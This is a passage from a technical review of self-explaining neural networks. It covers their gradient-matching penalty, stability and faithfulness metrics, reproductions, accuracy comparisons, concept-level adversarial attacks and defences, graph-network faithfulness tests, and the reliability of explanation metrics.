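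The product rule shows more precisely what the penalty measures. The gradient of $\sum_i\theta_i h_i$ has one part from the changing concepts, $\sum_i \theta_i\nabla h_i$, and another from the changing coefficients, $\sum_i h_i\nabla\theta_i$. The penalty subtracts the part from the concepts, which leaves

$$\mathcal L_\theta = \Big\|\sum_i h_i(x)\,\nabla\theta_i(x)\Big\|.$$

Constant coefficients make this zero. But coefficients that change quickly can also make it small, provided that their effects on the output cancel.

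This can happen in a SENN that approximates the running example, $\max(x_1,x_2)$, using the raw inputs as features and $(s, 1-s)$ as coefficients, where $s = 1/(1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)})$. For large $\beta$, almost all the weight goes to the larger number. The penalty is never above 0.32 and is close to zero except in a band around the line $x_1 = x_2$. This band narrows as $\beta$ grows, so the average penalty over the inputs tends to zero. But on the line, the coefficients change $\beta/2$ times as fast as the input, and this rate grows without limit as $\beta$ does. The penalty directly rewards one kind of faithfulness, agreement with the slope, but encourages stability only indirectly.

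The full training loss has three terms:

$$\text{loss} = E_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_\theta + \xi\,E_{\text{rec}}.$$

$E_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ weights the gradient-matching penalty. $E_{\text{rec}}$, weighted by $\xi$, applies only when the network learns its concepts. It measures how poorly a second network reconstructs the input from them. This loss is still in use, for example in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025).

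The penalty contains a gradient, so each training step has to differentiate that gradient, which is slow. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020), which introduced a rival design called FLINT, timed the training of SENN and FLINT on the same hardware for the same number of passes through the data. On MNIST, SENN took 2,311 seconds and FLINT 518. On QuickDraw, a set of simple drawings, SENN took 10,548 seconds and FLINT 1,207.

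### Learning concepts and showing them

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for learned concepts. The concepts should preserve the relevant information in the input, a few non-overlapping concepts should be enough to describe each input, and people should be able to understand them immediately.

In a self-explaining network, the function $h$ that computes the concepts is trained as the first half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. This training encourages the concepts to preserve information about the input. A sparsity term keeps the description short by favouring only a few active concepts per input. Each concept is given a meaning by displaying its prototypes, the training examples for which $h_i(x)$ is highest.

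In the paper's MNIST example, one concept's prototypes are mostly diagonal strokes like those in a 7, and this concept counted strongly towards the predictions for both digits shown. Another concept's prototypes are mostly stylised 2s, and it counted towards one prediction and against the other. On CIFAR-10, the concepts were mainly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The network misclassified one deer as a ship, and the explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer".

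Graduate students at the University of Amsterdam rebuilt the method from scratch and found serious problems with these concepts (Elbaghdadi, Hussain et al., 2020, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*). They point out that illustrating a concept with its highest-scoring images is arbitrary, because the lowest-scoring ones would suggest a different meaning. Sparsity limits how many concepts are active but does not stop them from overlapping, and a single concept can mix several properties, such as a digit's thickness and its roundness. They also note that a coefficient is misleading without the concept's value, since a positive coefficient lowers the output when that value is negative.

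*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, by another group of students, adds that an autoencoder may keep details that help reconstruction but are irrelevant to the prediction, such as the slant of a digit. *It's FLAN time! Summing feature-wise latent representations for interpretability* (2021) observes that every concept is computed from the whole input, so the concepts' contributions no longer explain the role of individual input features.

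Both student groups replaced the autoencoder with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a probability distribution and encourages the concepts to vary independently. Varying one concept's value and decoding the results produces a row of images that illustrates the concept, for instance by showing a digit getting wider. Elbaghdadi and colleagues found these displays easier to interpret, but some concepts still overlapped.

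### Measuring stability and faithfulness on concepts

For a SENN, the explanation is $\theta(x)$ and the units of explanation are concepts, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\theta(x)-\theta(x')\|_2}{\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2}.$$

With raw features, this is the ordinary local Lipschitz estimate. Unlike most other explainers, a SENN is differentiable end to end, so gradient ascent can be used to search for the neighbour with the largest ratio.

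The new denominator makes it hard to compare a SENN that learns its concepts with explainers that score pixels. If we multiply every concept by 10 and divide every coefficient by 10, the predictions and the gradient-matching penalty stay the same, and the decoder can undo the scaling when it reconstructs the input. But the stability ratio becomes 100 times smaller. The ratio also falls when the concepts change a lot, so a low ratio doesn't rule out attacks on the concepts.

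To measure faithfulness, they remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero and compare the drop in the output with the coefficient. This adapts the single-feature faithfulness correlation. When $g$ is a sum, the drop in the raw output is exactly the concept's contribution:

$$F(x) = \operatorname{corr}_i\big(\theta_i(x),\; f(x) - f(x)\big|_{\theta_i=0}\big) = \operatorname{corr}_i\big(\theta_i(x),\; \theta_i(x)h_i(x)\big).$$

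Unlike removing pixels or words, this requires no baseline value and never gives the network an off-distribution input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that the test is therefore more reliable for a SENN than for other models.

But the result depends heavily on which numbers the evaluator treats as the scores. Suppose the coefficients are $(1, 2, 3)$ and the concepts are $(3, 1, 0.1)$. The drops are then $(3, 2, 0.3)$, and their correlation with the coefficients is −0.99, even for an ordinary linear model whose coefficients are exactly right. If the evaluator used the contributions $\theta_i h_i$ as scores, the correlation would be 1 for every SENN with a sum, whatever it had learned. (Measuring the drop in probability, as they did for classifiers, changes these figures somewhat because probability is not a linear function of the raw output.)

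### The 2018 results

The quantitative tests used MNIST, several UCI datasets and the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, with some examples from CIFAR-10. The SENNs used raw features on the tabular data and learned their concepts on images. The tests compared them with LIME, SHAP, occlusion, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

The SENNs were consistently and substantially more stable than every rival. In the paper's poster, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report a ratio of 0.01 for SENN, 6.23 for LIME, and between 0.91 and 1.66 for the other five explainers tested on a single image of a 7 with a little random noise added. Their larger comparisons covered many MNIST images and five UCI datasets, where the rivals were LIME and SHAP.

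They searched for a SENN's worst neighbour by following gradients, but used Bayesian optimisation with a limited number of evaluations for its rivals. A gradient search is usually better at finding bad neighbours in hundreds of dimensions, so the rivals' true ratios probably exceed their estimates by more than SENN's does. This should bias the comparison against SENN, which makes its lead more convincing. (The bias could go the other way if the gradient search got stuck, since any search that fails makes an explainer look stable.)

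Other differences could favour SENN. LIME's sampling noise inflates its ratio, and the MNIST comparison is between a few concept coefficients and 784 pixel scores, which are on a different scale. A SENN also explains only its own predictions, so if the other methods explained an ordinary convolutional network, as one of the paper's captions suggests, part of the gap may come from the models rather than the explanation methods. The UCI comparison is fairer than the MNIST one because every explainer scored the same raw features.

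The paper gives less evidence on faithfulness. It plots the correlations for LIME, SHAP and SENNs on four UCI datasets (ionosphere, heart, diabetes and abalone), but its text doesn't state the values or rank the methods. It also plots results for a SENN with learned concepts on MNIST, where LIME and SHAP have no comparable scores.

On the COMPAS and breast-cancer data, SENNs trained with stronger penalties (larger $\lambda$) had more stable coefficients, but very strong penalties reduced accuracy. Moderate penalties often raised accuracy slightly, probably because they also discourage overfitting. In one COMPAS example, two defendants differed only in whether the record listed them as African American. The SENN trained with the penalty gave them more similar explanations than the one trained without it.

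So the penalty improves stability in practice, even though a small penalty does not guarantee it. One likely reason is that ordinary training rarely produces coefficients whose rapid changes cancel as neatly as in the max example.

### What the design costs in accuracy

All three NeurIPS reviewers wanted more evidence of accuracy, and the appendix to the published paper reports some. On MNIST, a SENN reached 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the penalty at its strongest setting, $\lambda = 1$. On COMPAS it reached 82.02%, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as on par with regularised models of that size.

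They conclude that interpretability and performance may not conflict. Later comparisons support this for easy datasets but not for harder ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent from *ProtoVAE* (2022), which introduced another self-explaining design, and from the FLINT paper. Both papers include an ordinary network trained for comparison.

| Dataset | SENN, *ProtoVAE* | Ordinary network, *ProtoVAE* | SENN, FLINT paper | Ordinary network, FLINT paper |
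|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.3 | 91.5 | 84.2 | 90.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 83.9 | 77.8 | 84.7 |
| QuickDraw | 79.3 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.5 | 92.3 | not tested | not tested |

In both *ProtoVAE* and the FLINT paper, SENN was about seven points behind on CIFAR-10. On QuickDraw, it was seven points behind in one paper and level in the other, so the gap also depends on the network inside. *ProtoVAE* makes the cleaner comparison because it used the same backbone for every model, while the SENNs in the FLINT paper kept the architectures that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had proposed.

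*It's FLAN time!*, a later paper, also found a smaller advantage for SENN over logistic regression on COMPAS. It reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On COMPAS, SENN scored 0.910, logistic regression 0.905, and an ordinary neural network 0.915. On the Adult income data, SENN scored 0.865, below logistic regression's 0.892.

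### Attempts to reproduce the results

Elbaghdadi and colleagues obtained accuracies close to the originals, 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy significantly more than the 2018 paper reported. They also struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense, and those they found were not typical. They caution that these differences do not invalidate the original results, since many details can affect an experiment.

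They wrote their own code partly because the public version seemed to contain a major bug. Both comparisons in the accuracy table used the public code, so the bug may have affected their SENN figures. The MNIST figures, at least, are within half a point of the independent version's.

Gandini and Genoni used the Amsterdam reproduction's code in *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, a 2024–25 course project at the University of Trento. They also reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, but judged SENN's explanations not meaningful and those from Integrated Gradients and LIME more faithful and easier to interpret. Because their analysis was mainly qualitative and relied on the same code, it adds only modest independent support. Still, two groups with no stake in the method found that SENN could be highly accurate without learning understandable concepts.

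A test in the FLINT paper suggests one reason. The test shuffled each image's concept values, so that the coefficient for one concept multiplied the value of another. If the prediction depended on which concepts were present, accuracy should have fallen sharply. SENN's accuracy fell by only 0.5 points on MNIST and 0.3 on QuickDraw, although it fell by 10.9 on Fashion-MNIST and 17.5 on CIFAR-10. FLINT's accuracy fell by 74 to 88 points on the same datasets.

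A SENN's concepts can have no effect on its output in this way if the network that computes $\theta(x)$ does the classification. Suppose the coefficients for the class "7" are $(5, 5)$ and those for "2" are $(1, 1)$. With concept values of $(0.2, 0.8)$, the class scores are 5 and 1, and swapping the values changes neither. The coefficients alone determine the class here, as the NeurIPS reviewer feared, so the prototypes do little to explain the classification to a user.

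Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, tested SENN on breast-cancer data against their own method, ExpO. ExpO trains an ordinary network with a penalty on how badly a linear fit predicts its outputs near each training point. LIME or a similar tool then explains the trained network. They found that SENN's design "seriously impaired its accuracy" compared with ExpO tuned for accuracy, though LIME's explanations fitted the SENN better than the ExpO model. When they strengthened the penalty until the ExpO model was only as accurate as the SENN, LIME's explanations of the ExpO model were both more faithful and more stable than its explanations of the SENN.

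They also tested the SENN's own explanations, which allows a comparison of two explainers on the same model. The table gives the mean squared error when each explanation is used to predict the output at nearby points, and the mean squared change in the explanation between nearby points. Lower is better for both.

| Explanation of the SENN | Prediction error | Change in explanation |
|---|---|---|
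| LIME | 0.013 | 0.00075 |
| Its own coefficients | 0.000031 | 0.0021 |

The SENN's own coefficients predicted its behaviour about 400 times more accurately than LIME's did, but were almost three times less stable. A penalty that rewards agreement with the slope should produce this pattern. In the 2018 ranking, however, LIME was far less stable than SENN. The results may differ because Plumb and colleagues averaged over random neighbours instead of searching for the worst one.

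## What the measures miss in self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define a SENN's explanation as a list of pairs, each containing a concept's value $h_i(x)$ and its coefficient $\theta_i(x)$. Users need both, but the stability measure scores only the change in the coefficients, so an explanation can get a good score even if its concept values have changed completely.

### Attacks that change the concepts

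Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked a SENN with 12 concepts that they had trained on MNIST. They took an image $x$ with label $y$ and a target image $x_t$ of a different digit, then searched near $x$ for an altered image $x^*$ that minimised

$$\|h(x^*) - h(x_t)\|_2 + \lambda\, L_y(f(x^*), y).$$

The first term moves the concept values towards those of the target. The second, the classification loss, discourages any change of label. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3, which is large if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in attacks on MNIST.

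In Zheng and colleagues' main example, an altered 9 kept its label but had concept values close to those of a 2. They had expected the coefficients to become more like a 2's as well, and they do not settle why the coefficients hardly changed. The shuffling test in the FLINT paper suggests that on MNIST the label probably depends mostly on the coefficients, so the concept values can change without affecting it.

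The attack also worked across the test set. For each image, they tried 100 random targets from other classes and recorded how close the altered image's concept values came to a target's. The distance was typically smaller than the distance between an unaltered image and its nearest neighbour of the same class.

They also attacked PrototypeDL, a network by Li and colleagues that compares each input with learned prototypes, which a decoder can display as digits. The concept values are the distances to 15 prototypes, and their coefficients are the last layer's weights. These weights are the same for every input, so the local Lipschitz estimate is exactly 0, the best possible score.

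One unaltered image of a 2 was 0.23 from its nearest prototype, also a 2. After the attack, the network still predicted 2, but the nearest prototype was a 0 at a distance of 0.94, while the two prototypes of a 2 were 1.12 and 1.29 away. Zheng and colleagues display five examples, and in four of them the nearest prototype changed to a wrong digit. In the fifth, an altered 7 was still closest to a 7.

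PrototypeDL's explanation is faithful even after the attack, since the last layer uses those distances. The instability comes from the part of the model that computes them. But a user who is told that a 2 looks most like a 0 will still be confused, and a stability score of 0 does not reflect this.

Dividing by the change in the concepts makes the problem worse. Suppose a small change to an image moves a SENN's coefficients from $(2, 1)$ to $(2.1, 1)$. If the concept values go from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.8, 0.1)$, the stability ratio is $0.1/0.1 = 1$. If they go to $(0.1, 0.9)$ instead, the explanation changes more, because the dominant concept is different, but the ratio falls to 0.09, a score about 11 times better.

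One way to avoid this is to divide the change in the contributions $\theta_i h_i$ by the change in the input. The contributions change by 0.12 in the mild case and by 1.78 in the severe one. Unlike the original ratio, this measure is also unaffected by rescaling the concepts and coefficients.

### Training the concepts to be stable

Zheng and colleagues suggest repairing the concept network by training it on attacked images or by adding a Lipschitz condition that limits how fast the concepts change with the input.

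Sarkar, Gupta and Iyengar (2019), in *Enforcing Linearity in DNN succours Robustness and Adversarial Image Generation*, had a similar idea in the same year. Their network has the form of a SENN, and one term of its training loss is

$$\beta_1\|h(x) - h(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2 + \beta_2\|\theta(x) - \theta(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2,$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is a copy of $x$ altered to fool the classifier. This penalises changes in both halves of the explanation. Their aim was accuracy under attack, though, so they chose perturbations that push the label to change. Zheng and colleagues' attack keeps the label and changes only the concepts, and training on the first kind of perturbation may not protect against the second.

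In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) trained concept bottleneck models directly to resist changes in their concepts. These models learn concepts from human labels and predict the class from those concepts alone. The erasure attack in the paper is designed to make a concept that is present disappear without changing the predicted class. The table gives the percentage of targeted concepts that the attack changed on a version of MNIST with labelled concepts, on bird photographs and on knee X-rays.

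| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and classes together | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Concepts first, then classes | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Robust training | 18 | 23 | 1 |

Robust training adds images altered to cause as many concept errors as possible. The version in the table trains only the concepts for the first half of the run, then the whole model. It greatly reduced the attack's success, but the attack could still erase almost a quarter of the bird concepts.

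A second attack both removes existing concepts and introduces false ones. Sinha and colleagues measured its effect with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of concepts present both before and after the attack, divided by the number present at either time. On the bird photographs, the similarity was 0.20 for the model that learned concepts and classes together and 0.54 after robust training. If the number of concepts stays the same, about a third of the original concepts survived in the first model and about 70% in the second.

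They conclude that concepts are harder to attack when a model learns them first than when it learns everything together. The erasure results support this, but the combined attack on the X-rays changed concept values more in the model that learned concepts first (1.06 on average) than in the one that learned everything together (0.57). As with any search for the worst neighbour, a stronger attack might succeed where these failed.

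SENNs could not use this defence unchanged, because it compares an altered image's concepts with human labels, and a SENN usually learns its concepts without them. A developer could instead use the unaltered image's concept values as the target. A concept network could then meet the target perfectly by giving every image the same values, but the reconstruction term in a SENN's loss should discourage this.

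### Scoring the stability of concepts

Several works from 2026 measure the stability of the concepts themselves. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) define Concept Stability as the Jaccard similarity between the active concepts of a clean image and those of a corrupted copy. They know of no earlier standard metric for this in concept bottleneck models, although Sinha and colleagues had used the same formula four years before.

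Their own model represents concepts in a curved space where general concepts, such as "animal", contain more specific ones. They tested it on small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects. A standard concept bottleneck model's similarity score fell as low as 0.3 under noise, while theirs scored about 0.3 higher on average. A model that activates every concept for every image would score a perfect 1, so they made both models activate the same number of concepts on average before comparing scores.

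The Jaccard similarity measures which concepts are active but not how strongly. It also includes images whose predicted class changed, where the concepts arguably should change too. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) has this second problem as well. Under the most severe corruption, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the model. But accuracy also fell, from 70–75% to 27–35%, so in many of these cases the explanation changed along with the prediction.

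Their results also show that the scale of the numbers can hide a change. One of their three models produces 2,048 concept values that are all nearly equal, then standardises each one by dividing by its usual spread, which is about 0.00001. Randomly removing pixels from a photograph of a cockatoo lowered the top concept's raw value only from 0.00066 to 0.00058, but its standardised value fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model changed its prediction to an egret. Anyone monitoring the raw values would have seen almost no change, because they moved by less than 0.1% overall even under the most severe corruption.

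Zhang, Prasse and colleagues then used the differences between concepts to improve the models. They calculated how far each concept's value moves on average over ten kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, removed the concepts that moved most, and retrained the last layer on the rest. On moderately corrupted images, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on bird photographs. Random selections of the same size never improved on the original model, so the gain came from the choice of concepts. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.5 points for two of the models and 1.6 for the third. The method needs no attacked images when training the concepts, but it doesn't make any concept more stable.

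A concept value can also change because the image's content has changed. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) separate this from model instability by using an image generator with adjustable concepts. Their concept flip rate counts the concepts that change in the generated image, while decision function sensitivity measures how far the classifier's own concept values move. Decision function sensitivity was more consistently related to changes in the predicted class, probably because many of the flipped concepts were irrelevant to the class.

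They also compared a concept bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier built on the same network. On the bird dataset, the concept model's predictions changed more often at every size of perturbation, but only one of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler dataset of ten classes, both models' predictions hardly changed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that a concept layer changes where a model is sensitive without making it more stable overall.

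### A zero penalty with unstable coefficients

Coefficients can be unstable even when the concepts are fixed. The SENN that approximated $\max(x_1, x_2)$ had unstable coefficients despite a small average penalty, and for the max function itself the penalty can be exactly zero. Take the raw inputs as concepts, so $h(x) = x$, and let the coefficients equal the gradient. Then

$$\theta(x)^\top x = \max(x_1, x_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal L_\theta = \|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)\| = 0$$

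wherever the gradient exists, which is everywhere except on the line $x_1 = x_2$. Yet the coefficients still flip between the two running inputs, with a stability ratio of 100.

The example also satisfies the formal stability condition for self-explaining models, except on the line itself. The condition lets the radius $\delta$ depend on the input. The coefficients are constant within 0.007 of $(1.01, 1.00)$, so the condition holds there with $L = 0$. The measured ratio is high because an evaluator fixes the radius in advance, and a radius of 0.1 reaches across the line.

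The same thing happens in real networks. A ReLU network without bias terms is linear on each of its pieces, so its output equals its gradient multiplied by its input. One can therefore describe it as a SENN whose coefficients are its gradient and whose penalty is zero. Its explanations are as easy to manipulate as the gradients that Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues attacked.

The penalty misses this because it constrains too little. With ten raw features there are ten coefficients, and each can change with each of the ten inputs, which gives 100 rates of change. The penalty depends on only ten weighted sums of these rates, and large rates can cancel within a sum. To control stability directly, a developer would have to penalise the change in $\theta$ itself, as Sarkar and colleagues do.

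Self-explaining networks are also trained with a penalty on the distance between the coefficients $\theta$ and the derivative of the output with respect to the concepts $h$. The penalty is meant to make the two equal, but as printed it appears to have no effect. Separate branches of the network compute $h$ and $\theta$, so software that differentiates $\theta^\top h$ with respect to $h$ treats $\theta$ as fixed and returns exactly $\theta$, which makes the distance zero whatever the network has learned.

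### Successors in survival analysis and reinforcement learning

*CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) adapts SENN to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a patient's death. The standard Cox model gives each patient a risk proportional to $e^{f(x)}$, where $f$ is a linear function of the patient's features. CoxSE replaces this linear function with $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$ and keeps SENN's gradient-matching penalty. Using raw features removes the problem of unstable concepts.

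The self-explaining network was as accurate as an ordinary neural network. On records of 458,117 cancer patients, it ranked 84.37% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, compared with 84.35% for the ordinary network and 80.05% for the linear Cox model. Its explanations were also more stable than those SHAP produced for the ordinary network, which Alabdallah and colleagues credit to the penalty.

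The penalty weights make that explanation doubtful. Cross-validation gave a weight of 0.5 for a synthetic dataset with a linear risk function, but weights between 0.000003 and 0.00004 for the other four datasets, which may be too small to have much effect. Part of CoxSE's lead in stability may also come from the fact that it reports slopes, while SHAP reports contributions, which have to change with the input.

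There is a mathematical reason why tuning might favour such small weights. With raw features and no constant term, a zero penalty means that $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$ everywhere, which is true only of functions whose output doubles when every input doubles. One of the synthetic datasets uses

$$f(x) = 3x_0^2 + 2x_1^2 + x_2^2,$$

whose output quadruples. No SENN of this form can match the function exactly and have a zero penalty. For example, the coefficients $(3x_0, 2x_1, x_2)$ give the right output, but the true slopes are twice as large. The penalty pushes against accuracy here, so a developer who tunes for accuracy will tend to turn it off. The coefficients may then no longer show how sensitive the risk is to each feature, which is how Alabdallah and colleagues interpret them.

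One stability measure for self-explaining Cox models divides the angle between two explanations by the distance between their inputs. It uses angles because multiplying the model's output $f$ by a positive constant does not change how the model ranks patients, so it should not change the stability score either. But angles also ignore differences in length between explanations from the same model. If one patient's coefficients are all twice as large as a neighbour's, that patient's risk is twice as sensitive to every feature, but the angle between the two explanations is zero. Dividing all of a model's explanations by their average length would remove the arbitrary scale and keep these differences.

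*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* describes a SENN that selects which base stations a phone should connect to. This SENN also uses raw features, partly because learned concepts are often hard to interpret. Over 15 simulated episodes, its average return was 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best rule-based method.

The paper's stability results are harder to interpret. The printed formula divides the change in the model's output, rather than the change in its coefficients, by the change in the concepts. For the two inputs in the running example, the formula gives 0 because the output is 1.01 for both. If the researchers computed it as printed, they measured how smooth the model's decisions are rather than how stable its explanations are. They also report that returns fell as both the penalty weight and this ratio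 rose, although a stronger penalty should lower the ratio.

### Removing a concept from the final sum

The faithfulness score for SENNs is partly circular. It correlates each coefficient $\theta_i$ with the drop in the model's output when concept $h_i$ is set to zero. If the model combines its concepts with a plain sum, that drop is $\theta_i h_i$, so $\theta_i$ appears in both of the quantities being correlated.

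Suppose a SENN computes $f(x) = x_1$ at the point $(1, 1, 1)$ with the coefficients $(3, -4, 2)$. They add up to the correct output of 1, but they should be $(1, 0, 0)$, because only the first feature affects the function. Setting each coefficient to zero in turn lowers the output by $3$, $-4$ and $2$, so the correlation between the coefficients and these drops is 1. Any coefficients that are not all equal would give the same correlation at this point, because every concept value is 1.

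The test also misses any effect that a feature has through the other coefficients. For example, a medical model might have two features, age $a$ (on a standardised scale) and smoking $s$, which is 1 for smokers and 0 for non-smokers. Its output is $(1+s)\,a$, with a coefficient of $1+s$ for age and 0 for smoking. For a smoker with $a = 1$, the output is 2. Setting the smoking coefficient to zero changes nothing, so smoking appears irrelevant. But if the same patient didn't smoke, the age coefficient would be 1 instead of 2, which would halve the output.

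The gradient-matching penalty does detect this. The slope with respect to $s$ is 1 and the coefficient is 0, so the penalty is 1. The penalty is therefore a better check on whether the coefficients describe the whole model, even though it is meant for training the network.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have a reasonable defence, because a SENN calculates its prediction only from its coefficients and concepts. Most explainers produce their scores after the model has made its prediction, so the scores could be unrelated to it. In a SENN, the contributions $\theta_i h_i$ show exactly how the last step combined the concepts, and no experiment is needed to confirm this. The removal test could add evidence only about which inputs or concepts the whole network depends on, but it removes the wrong thing to test that.

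A fairer test changes the input and reruns the whole network, including the part that computes the coefficients. Alabdallah and colleagues did this indirectly by comparing CoxSE's contributions with SHAP values for the same model. The two rankings agreed much better than for a rival design that adds up a separate function of each feature. The reinforcement-learning paper instead reports that its explanations, averaged over many decisions, correlate strongly with gradient times input. This is weaker evidence, since a penalty that makes $\theta_i$ equal the gradient also makes $\theta_i x_i$ equal gradient times input.

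### Faithfulness in self-explainable graph networks

Graph neural networks classify inputs made of connected nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. Self-explainable versions also pick out the part of the graph, or subgraph, that supposedly led to the prediction. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) tested four such models by deleting parts of the input graph, so the test includes every route by which a node can affect the output.

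The tests used two datasets of molecules and two of synthetic graphs. Fid⁺ is the share of graphs for which deleting the explanation changes whether the prediction is correct, so higher is better. Fid⁻ is the same share when only the explanation remains, so lower is better. Unfaithfulness is also measured with only the explanation remaining, but it compares the predicted probabilities with those for the full graph. Every test was repeated with random subgraphs of the same size in place of the explanations.

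They excluded one model from the synthetic datasets for poor accuracy, which left 42 comparisons. Going by the rounded averages, the random subgraph did at least as well as the model's own explanation in 15 of them. The table gives some of the results, with the random subgraph's score in brackets.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Fid⁺ (higher is better) | Fid⁻ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, molecules (BBBP) | 86% | 0.33 (0.22) | 0.07 (0.20) |
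| GISST, molecules (BBBP) | 87% | 0.16 (0.20) | 0.29 (0.21) |
| PIGNN+T, synthetic (Ba2Motif) | 98% | 0.58 (0.56) | 0.21 (0.57) |
| PIGNN+P, synthetic (Ba2Motif) | 100% | 0.01 (0.50) | 0.59 (0.50) |

In the last row's dataset, the label depends only on whether the graph contains a house shape or a ring of five nodes. The model classified every graph correctly, but deleting its explanation changed almost no predictions, while deleting a random subgraph changed half of them. The explanations must usually have pointed to parts of the graph that the model did not need.

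Comparing explanations with random subgraphs also reveals misleadingly good scores. On a second set of molecules, the explanations from a model called ProtGNN had an unfaithfulness of 0.00, the best possible, but so did random subgraphs. However, using random subgraphs of equal size only partly controls for the fact that deleting nodes, like removing pixels from an image, produces inputs unlike the training data.

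Christiansen and colleagues suggest a reason for the poor results that also applies to SENNs. Three of the four models predict from prototypes, and their explanations are faithful to those prototypes by construction. But to show a user which atoms mattered, the model has to translate the prototypes back into nodes and edges, and this translation is usually inexact. A SENN has a similar problem when it illustrates a concept with the training images that score highest on it, because the images don't convey exactly what the score measures.

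Researchers still test self-explaining models by changing their internal representations. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) describes a network that represents a graph through its subgraphs, and a faithfulness test that masks these representations but leaves the graph unchanged. Like setting a SENN's coefficient to zero, this avoids strange inputs. But it tests only the layers after the mask, so a high score doesn't establish that removing the corresponding parts of the graph, such as atoms in a molecule, would change the prediction.

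## Whether the measures are reliable and agree with one another

Checking a faithfulness score directly would require knowing the correct attribution, so researchers test the metrics indirectly. They check whether a metric gives consistent results and agrees with others that are supposed to measure the same thing. They also test metrics on cases where they know the answer in advance, such as a transparent model or a deliberately damaged explanation.

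### Treating metrics like psychological tests

Psychologists who design a test of anxiety cannot observe anxiety directly either. They distinguish the test's validity (whether it measures anxiety) from its reliability (whether its results are consistent). Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

Tomsett and colleagues applied this idea to faithfulness metrics for image explanations. In their analogy, the neural network is the person being tested, each explainer is a test, each image is an examiner who gives all the tests, and the metric is the scoring rule. They admit that the analogy is imperfect, but it suggested three checks:

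- Inter-rater reliability: does a metric rank the explainers in the same order on different images?
- Inter-method reliability: do the scores of different explainers rise and fall together from image to image?
- Internal consistency: do different metrics give similar scores to the same explanations?

They measured inter-rater reliability with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

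where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. With only two explainers and many images, it equals $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which the first explainer wins. Researchers often consider ratings unreliable when alpha is below 0.65, which in the two-explainer case means that the better explainer wins on fewer than about 90% of images.

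Tomsett and colleagues used a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 86% accuracy. They explained its predictions on all 10,000 test images with the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP for deep networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the layers. They added an edge detector as a control because it produces similar-looking maps without using the network. They computed the single-feature faithfulness correlation from 2018 and AOPC, the average drop in output as pixels are removed in order of rank. For AOPC, they removed up to 100 pixels, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and replaced each with the average colour of the dataset or a random colour.

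| Metric | Alpha, average colour | Alpha, random colour |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature faithfulness correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, highest-ranked first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, lowest-ranked first | 0.23 | 0.28 |

These figures leave out the edge detector. Including it raised the highest alpha to 0.48, because the metrics ranked it more consistently than they ranked the real explainers. With two explainers, an alpha of 0.04 would mean that the better one ranks first on only 60% of images.

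A metric with a low alpha may still be right, since one explainer may be better on some images and worse on others. But an explainer's average score over a dataset is then little help in deciding which explanation to trust for the next image. Earlier studies had reported only these averages.

Inter-method reliability is harder to interpret. The average correlation between explainers' scores was 0.13 to 0.18 for the faithfulness correlation and 0.47 to 0.67 for AOPC with the highest-ranked pixels perturbed first. AOPC's higher figure is not clearly an advantage, because it may partly reflect how easily the network loses confidence in each image. A score that measured only this and ignored the explanation would have a correlation of 1.

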